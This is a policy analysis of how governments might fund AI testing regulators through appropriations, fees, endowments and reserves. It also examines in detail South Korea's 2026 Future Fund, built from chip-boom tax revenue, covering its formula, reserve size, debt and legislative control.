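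A government can get much of the same information without buying shares by giving inspectors a legal right to see internal tests. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. This seems a better way to promote safety than owning a large stake, because the government would not lose money by acting on what the evaluators found.

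If a government takes shares in AI companies, it should separate the people who manage them from the people who regulate the companies, and require the managers to publish any contact they have with the regulator. Selling the shares gradually and buying other assets would reduce both the conflict of interest and the financial risk.

### Ways to pay for oversight

Suppose an AI testing body needs $100 million a year, and its government collects $10 billion a year in AI revenue. A crash then cuts that revenue by 60 percent for three years and AI companies' sales by 30 percent. People keep using existing models, so the testers have as much work as before.

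The simplest arrangement is an annual appropriation. Legislators can question how the testers spend the money and increase it when the work grows. If they cut every agency by 20 percent in the crash, the testers would have $80 million left. Legislators can also neglect a regulator in good years, as they did with MMS.

Fees make the industry pay for its own supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug makers since 1992. The National Commission recommended fees for offshore oil too, partly because future legislators would have less incentive to cut an agency that taxpayers did not fund. At the time, inspection fees covered only about 3 percent of the offshore regulator's budget.

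The effect on the testers' budget depends on how the government sets the fee. If it charges a fixed percentage of sales, a 30 percent fall in sales cuts the budget from $100 million to $70 million. If it instead divides the testers' budget among the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission broadly does, five companies pay $20 million each and the testers keep their $100 million. If two companies fail, the other three must pay $33.3 million each. Congress has capped the annual fee for each nuclear reactor, and a similar cap of, say, $25 million per AI company would leave the testers with $75 million from the remaining three.

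Companies that pay for a regulator may expect a say in its work. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review new drugs. Faster reviews can help patients, but the same bargain with AI developers could reward testers for finishing quickly. A government can reduce this risk by setting the fee in law and charging it whether a model passes or fails. It can also leave the companies out of decisions about how long tests take.

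If the testers received a fixed share of AI revenue, their budget would grow in a boom without a vote, but a 1 percent share would drop from $100 million to $40 million in the crash. Their budget could fall even while AI companies prospered, because capital gains tax revenue depends on rising share prices. Testers whose pay depended on AI revenue would also have the same reason as the treasury to avoid slowing those companies down.

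The government could instead set up an *endowment*, a fund whose return pays for the work. At a real return of 3 percent, the endowment would need $3.33 billion, a third of one year's windfall, to provide $100 million a year. If it were invested like Norway's fund and lost 35 percent, as in Norges Bank's AI stress test, the annual return would fall to $65 million. The return would stay at $100 million if the endowment held assets whose value does not depend on AI.

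| Source of money | Budget in each crash year, $ million | Total shortfall over three years, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation, cut by 20 percent | 80 | 60 |
| Fee set as a percentage of sales | 70 | 90 |
| Fee that covers the whole budget | 100 | 0 |
| The same fee, capped, after two of five companies fail | 75 | 75 |
| 1 percent of AI revenue | 40 | 180 |
| Endowment invested like Norway's fund | 65 | 105 |
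| Endowment in assets unrelated to AI | 100 | 0 |

An endowment funds testing well in a crash but poorly in a long boom. If the cost of testing rises by 10 percent a year, the testers need $161 million after five years, and the endowment covers only 62 percent of that. They would then be in the same position as MMS was when drilling moved into deeper water. Legislators also have a harder time correcting poor work at an agency that never has to ask them for money.

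A fee that covers the whole budget, plus a reserve, is probably the best combination. The fee can rise with the workload, and legislators can still approve the budget each year. A reserve of $200 million would take only 2 percent of one year's windfall. If two companies failed and a cap kept the fee from rising, the reserve could cover the $25 million annual gap for eight years.

### Money for the American and British testing bodies

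Governments first funded the testing of advanced AI with small sums from general taxation. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. For fiscal 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both decisions came before most of the revenue boom.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026). That is ten times the 2024 figure, but only about one dollar for every $6,000 that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on AI in the United States in 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money after authorizing it, and could appropriate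 less. If AI share prices crashed in 2028, legislators would be deciding whether to renew the programme during a slump.

The draft would also require independent audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Private audits save public money, but an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

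Transformer reported that by early December members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, each of which would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law, so none has yet provided money. Their costs could differ greatly because each would give the regulator different work. The revised version of the proposal that began as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would require staffing for resident evaluators at every developer it covered.

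The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test them. Suppose companies release 20 advanced models a year, and each takes ten people three months to test. The regulator then needs 50 full-time testers. If a budget cut leaves it with 40, it can test only 16 models properly. It must either hold back the other four, which reduces company profits and tax revenue, or test all 20 less thoroughly.

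## South Korea's Future Fund as a test case

South Korea's Future Fund is large enough to test much of the advice on AI revenue. The National Assembly approved the fund, also called the Future Response Fund, on December 2, 2026, to save and invest tax revenue from the AI chip boom. It should start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of the 825 trillion won budget the Assembly passed the same day. President Lee Jae Myung announced the plan only in July, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue* (2026), so the government and legislators had less than five months to settle the design.

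### From chip profits to tax revenue

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres, earned operating profits of 146.7 trillion won and 98.2 trillion won respectively in the first half of 2026 (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). Korean companies pay an instalment of corporation tax in August and September, based on the first half of the year, and settle the rest the following year. Much of the tax on 2026 profits will therefore arrive in 2027.

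The stock market produced revenue sooner. From January to July, corporation tax revenue was only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier. Income tax revenue rose by 12.2 trillion won, helped by bonuses and property sales, and revenue from two taxes linked to share trading rose by a combined total of about 15 trillion won. If trading slows, the increase from those two taxes could disappear within months, even if the chip makers remain profitable.

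Officials repeatedly raised their forecasts. For 2026, they first expected 390.2 trillion won of national tax revenue, then 415.4 trillion in April and about 465 trillion in September. The forecast for 2027 rose from 412 trillion to more than 500 trillion won by July, according to Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026), and reached 584.4 trillion in the government's budget plan, Financial News (2026) reports. That is a rise of about two-fifths before the year has begun, and a forecast this unstable could also be far too high.

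### How the formula works

The fund receives 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue from the 2027 budget and 39.2 trillion won of above-forecast revenue from 2026. The Korea Herald reports that the budget ministry attributes above-trend revenue to structural change or large economic swings, and above-forecast revenue to short-term surprises and forecasting errors. The chip boom caused most of the revenue in both categories.

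The formula applies to domestic taxes, which are national taxes other than customs duties and a few earmarked taxes. Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026) gives the ministry's definition:

above-trend revenue = domestic taxes in next year's budget − trend value

The trend value depends on the average yearly growth of domestic taxes over the past ten years. If revenue later falls below the trend, the government can move money from the fund back to the ordinary budget, as Jun (2026) explains in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*.

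The Asia Business Daily's *Will the Future Response Fund Exceed 100 Trillion Won* worked out a trend value shortly before the official announcement. It started from the 368 trillion won of domestic taxes in the revised 2026 budget and applied average growth of 6.1 percent:

368 × 1.061 = 390 trillion won

This is probably close to the official value. Adding the 158.5 trillion won above trend gives domestic taxes of 549 trillion won, or 94 percent of the national tax forecast for 2027. The share was 93 percent in the first half of 2026.

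The result depends heavily on the starting point and on the years used to measure growth. By December the government expected domestic taxes in 2026 to exceed the revised budget by 56.2 trillion won. The table shows the result if the path starts from that higher forecast or uses the growth of national taxes from their 2022 peak to 2025.

| Starting point, trillion won | Yearly growth | Trend value for 2027 | Above-trend revenue |
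|---|---|---|---|
| 368 (revised 2026 budget) | 6.1% (ten-year average) | 390 | 159 |
| 424 (latest estimate for 2026) | 6.1% (ten-year average) | 450 | 99 |
| 368 (revised 2026 budget) | −1.9% (2022 to 2025) | 361 | 188 |

Starting from the lower figure seems right, because the higher one would treat 56 trillion won of boom revenue as normal. A ten-year average is also much safer than a three-year one that begins at a peak. Averaging over 20 years would give the same figure, 6.1 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily.

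The starting point will matter even more in 2028. Suppose domestic taxes stay at 549 trillion won. If the path continues from 390 trillion, it reaches 414 trillion, and the government deposits another 135 trillion won. If the ministry restarts the path from 2027's revenue, it reaches 582 trillion. Revenue at a record high would then count as 33 trillion won below trend, and the government could withdraw that amount from the fund. A fixed starting point would prevent this, though the government would need to review it every few years in case the boom turned out to be permanent.

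Even 6.1 percent may be too optimistic for ordinary revenue growth. South Korea's workforce is likely to peak in 2027 and then shrink, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Will All Excess Tax Revenue Be Spent Through the Supplementary Budget?* Taxes on wages and consumption may therefore grow more slowly than in the past. If the projected path for ordinary revenue is too high, too much of the windfall goes into the ordinary budget.

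The ministry also applies the formula to budgeted rather than collected revenue. National taxes fell short of the forecast by 59 trillion won in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Oepyeong Fund' Becomes Savior for Historic Tax Revenue Shortfall*, and by 8.5 trillion in 2025, according to its *National Tax Revenue at 373.9 Trillion Won* (2026). A shortfall in 2027 as large as the one in 2023 would leave only about 100 trillion won above trend, less than the 158.5 trillion the government had planned to deposit. Correcting each deposit once the receipts are known, as California does, would reduce the risk of depositing too much.

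### When the deposits stop

The National Assembly Budget Office, which advises legislators, forecasts 167.8 trillion won of above-trend revenue in 2027, somewhat more than the ministry forecasts. It expects more in 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030, according to Lim (2026) in *201.5 Trillion Won 'Future Response Fund' Sets Sail*.

Above-trend revenue can disappear because revenue falls or because the trend path rises. If the path keeps growing by 6.1 percent a year from 390 trillion won in 2027, it will reach about 440 trillion in 2029. Domestic tax revenue would have to fall by a fifth from its 2027 level before none of it was above the path. If the ministry instead raises the path to include the boom years, deposits could stop while revenue is still high. All of the revenue would then go to the ordinary budget, leaving the government with a larger budget to protect and no new savings.

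### What the National Assembly approved

The September plan put 162.3 trillion won in the fund, including a few trillion from other government accounts. The 39.2 trillion of above-forecast revenue brought the total to 201.5 trillion. Lim reports that the government expects to divide the money among four project accounts and a reserve for future investment and years of low revenue.

| Use of the fund | Trillion won |
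|---|---|
| Growth industries, including AI | 13.7 |
| Regional development | 9.8 |
| Education and talent | 9.0 |
| Young people | 6.4 |
| All projects | 39.0 |
| Reserve | 129.2 |
| Everything else | 33.3 |
| Total | 201.5 |

The government first proposed 45.4 trillion won for projects. It later reduced this amount, mostly by moving 11 programmes costing 6.9 trillion won to the ordinary budget and other funds. These programmes include a child allowance, payments for births and marriages, and rental housing for young people.

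### How long the reserve would last

If no new revenue arrived and project spending stayed at its 2027 level, the reserve would last a little over three years:

129.2 ÷ 39.0 = 3.3 years

The fund also has to support the ordinary budget when revenue falls. The table adds two possible revenue shortfalls below the growth path, using the amounts by which revenue missed its forecasts in 2025 and 2023. It excludes investment returns.

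| Yearly demand on the reserve | Trillion won a year | Years the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Projects only | 39.0 | 3.3 |
| Projects and the 11 programmes moved elsewhere | 45.9 | 2.8 |
| Projects and a revenue gap of 8.5 trillion won | 47.5 | 2.7 |
| Projects and a revenue gap of 59 trillion won | 98.0 | 1.3 |

If new deposits pay for the projects in 2028 and then stop, as the Budget Office expects, the reserve would pay for the projects until about April 2032. If it also had to cover a gap of 59 trillion won a year, it would run out around April 2030.

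The usable reserve may also be smaller than 129.2 trillion won. The September plan would have used 12.5 trillion won of the reserve to replace government borrowing in 2027, according to Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026). The government also plans to give 5 trillion won of the fund's spare money to a state housing fund. If both amounts came out of the final reserve, 111.7 trillion won would remain, which is less than three years of project spending.

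The reserve is still large by the standards of most resource exporters, and the formula protects the ordinary budget considerably. With a path of 390 trillion won and revenue of 549 trillion, domestic taxes could fall by 29 percent before the ordinary budget lost anything. But the projects would have no such protection. If the government stopped them when deposits ended, it could keep the whole reserve for the ordinary budget, so the choice of projects matters as much as the size of the reserve.

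### Spending and debt

The formula limits how much of the windfall enters the ordinary budget, but it does not limit total spending. In the September plan, revenue rose by 205.6 trillion won compared with the original 2026 budget, and spending rose by 93 trillion won, or 12.8 percent. The government spent about 45 percent of the additional revenue and used the rest to reduce its deficit from 3.9 percent of GDP to about 0.1 percent.

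That deficit figure, which excludes the social security funds, shows that the rest of the government would spend roughly as much as it collected in 2027, leaving almost nothing to save. To put about 100 trillion won in a reserve, the government would have to borrow a similar amount. The above-forecast revenue from 2026 helps somewhat, but new debt would still offset most of the reserve.

Without the 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue, the planned deficit would be about 5.1 percent of GDP rather than 0.1 percent. If the trend started from the latest estimate for 2026, the deficit without above-trend revenue would be about 3.2 percent. Either of these higher figures is a better guide to the cuts or tax increases South Korea might need after the boom.

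Budget minister Park Hong-keun has promised to slow spending growth to 9, then 7, then 5 percent a year, according to Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026). Even if the government keeps that promise, the budget will reach about 1,010 trillion won in 2030, 185 trillion more than in 2027. Domestic taxes growing along the 6.1 percent path would supply about 76 trillion of the increase. The government would have to cover the rest with other revenue, such as social security contributions, or borrowing. A legal limit on spending growth, like the one proposed for Ireland, would be firmer than a minister's promise.

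The main opposition, the People Power Party, wanted to use the windfall to repay debt. The national debt is on course to rise from 1,519.8 trillion won in 2027 to almost 1,700 trillion by 2030, according to Financial News (2026). BizHanKook's *‘Surplus Tax Revenue’ or ‘Additional Tax Revenue’?* reports critics' concern that the part of the debt the state must repay from taxes will exceed 1,000 trillion won for the first time. Using the whole reserve for repayment would lower the debt from 48.3 to about 44.2 percent of GDP.

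Park argues that shares and bonds can earn more than the government pays in interest. If they earned one percentage point more, the reserve would gain about 1.3 trillion won a year, but a single 10 percent fall in its value would lose 12.9 trillion, or ten years of that gain. He also argues against repaying debt because the government would have to pay higher interest the next time it borrowed. This argument is weak, since a government with less debt usually finds it easier to borrow.

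The president's office argues more convincingly that nobody can be sure so much revenue will arrive again, and that changing course every year would make debt management less stable (Financial News, 2026). But South Korea can probably borrow in a slump more easily than a poor commodity exporter, so it has less need for a very large reserve. Keeping a smaller one and borrowing less would be cheaper and safer.

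The December agreement moved slightly in that direction. It gives the government a legal basis for using the fund's surplus to redeem bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). This permits the government to redeem bonds but does not require it to. Domestic taxes in 2026 were 56.2 trillion won above forecast, and the government set aside only 5 trillion of that to reduce borrowing.

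### Investment and recurring costs

The Budget Office's forecast implies that South Korea should invest almost all of the windfall. If the government collected 158.5 trillion won a year for two years and nothing afterwards, the method of dividing temporary revenue into income and capital would require it to invest 94 percent of the first year's revenue, assuming a 3 percent return. That would leave about 9 trillion won for ordinary spending that year.

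The September plan included about 6 trillion won of cash payments and similar support, according to Financial News' *6 Trillion Won in Cash-Like Support Programs Included in Future Response Fund* (2026). Nearly half was for a monthly allowance for children up to age 12. Another 1.2 trillion won would give people in 35 shrinking rural counties vouchers worth 150,000 won a month. The opposition had also supported payments for births and marriages, but it objected to monthly payments and to taking the money from the fund.

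Moving the child allowance to the ordinary budget was sensible, because lasting programmes need lasting revenue, but the move did not provide that revenue. The Assembly also added a net 4.1 trillion won to the 2027 budget, and the government will pay for it from the fund. The additions include childcare fees and veterans' allowances, which will cost money every year. Supporters can argue that help for young families is an investment in future workers, but most of the return would come after the Budget Office expects the deposits to stop.

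Other projects, including universities, regional infrastructure and new industries, look more like investment, but it is harder to tell whether they are good investments. *This Year's Excess Tax Revenue '50 Trillion Won Plus Alpha'* (Lee Hyo-jung, 2026) reports that for 125 of the 131 projects in the September plan, the government either accepted the ministry's request, increased the budget or added the project itself. The ministries may have made good proposals, but a strict selection process does not usually produce this result. The bill would usefully let regions take up to three years to spend some subsidies, which would give them less reason to rush into poor projects.

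None of the AI projects that the government named in September was for safety testing or regulation. It planned to spend 4.7 trillion won on developing frontier-level AI, 300 billion each on AI for manufacturing and on the data centre industry, and 250 billion on a programme called AI for All. The rest of the 131 projects could include a smaller one for safety, and the ordinary budget can also pay for such work. But the frontier-level models will need testing, and 1 percent of the money for developing them would be 47 billion won, or about $36 million.

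### Exposure to chips and AI

Several of the fund's investments could lose value at the same time as its revenue falls. Besides the AI projects, the September plan included 500 billion won for shares in the state-controlled electricity company, KEPCO, and 100 billion won for water supply to a chip manufacturing site. The government also plans to invest in the state water company, K-water, as part of its support for chip factories, according to Financial News (2026). If the chip industry shrinks, an electricity grid can serve other customers, but a water pipe to an unfinished chip factory may be worth very little.

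The larger risk is in the reserve, which the government wants to invest partly in shares. Samsung and SK hynix are the largest companies on the Korean stock market. If half of the reserve were in Korean shares and those shares lost half their value in a chip slump, the reserve would fall from 129.2 trillion to 96.9 trillion won, enough for two and a half years of projects instead of 3.3. Short-term bonds and foreign assets unrelated to AI would protect it better. The government plans to choose a specialist agency to manage the money, and should instruct it to count future chip taxes as part of what the state already owns.

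### Who controls the money

The fund gives the central government control of money that previously went to schools and regions automatically. Local governments receive 19.24 percent of domestic taxes and education offices 20.79 percent. Under those rules, they would have received about 63 trillion won of the 158.5 trillion above trend. The government's plan would keep the local percentage but leave out revenue that goes into the fund. Education grants would no longer depend on tax revenue at all:

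new grant = last year's grant × (1 + economic growth) × (1 + 35% × change in school-age population)

Both rates are yearly averages over three years, and growth includes inflation. If the economy grows by 6 percent a year and the number of school-age children falls by 2 percent, the grant rises by about 5.3 percent. If the formula produces a lower grant than the year before, the government makes up the difference.

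Schools would get steadier budgets, and an education office would no longer receive a large sum just because chip makers had a good year. But the reform moves risk to the central government. If domestic taxes fell by 59 trillion won, education grants would fall by about 12 trillion under the old percentage, but under the new rule the central government would have to cover that amount. Education officials and campaign groups want to keep the fixed share, although Park has promised not to cut school spending. Settling how to divide the money before the first deposit should at least help South Korea avoid the disputes that weakened Nigeria's oil account.

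The Assembly's finance committee warned in a review that the fund combined unstable revenue with broad government discretion and weak parliamentary control, as Kwon (2026) reports in *Future Response Fund Vulnerable to Revenue Swings*. Under the original bill, ministers could have changed major spending items by up to 30 percent without the Assembly's approval. The December agreement lowered the limit to 20 percent. If the limit applied to all 39 trillion won of projects, the amount ministers could change would fall from 11.7 trillion to 7.8 trillion won. This is an improvement, but 7.8 trillion won is still more than the whole account for young people.

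The reserve raises a bigger question about the legislature's control over spending. In September the government said it could use 96.9 trillion won of reserve money as policy needs arose, without a supplementary budget. The opposition pointed out that even 1 trillion won in a supplementary budget requires a government speech, approval by two committees and a vote of the full Assembly. An official replied that nothing in the fund bypasses the Assembly's budget review, according to Financial News (2026). Legislators can approve a plan in the yearly review, but that review may come too late to stop a withdrawal during the year.

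The 20 percent limit would be more useful with a strict condition for using the reserve. If revenue fell below a path that ministers could not change, the government could automatically withdraw up to the amount of the shortfall. Any other withdrawal would need a separate vote by legislators. Ministers could then respond quickly to a fall in chip tax revenue, but they would need that vote to spend the reserve on a popular programme in a good year.
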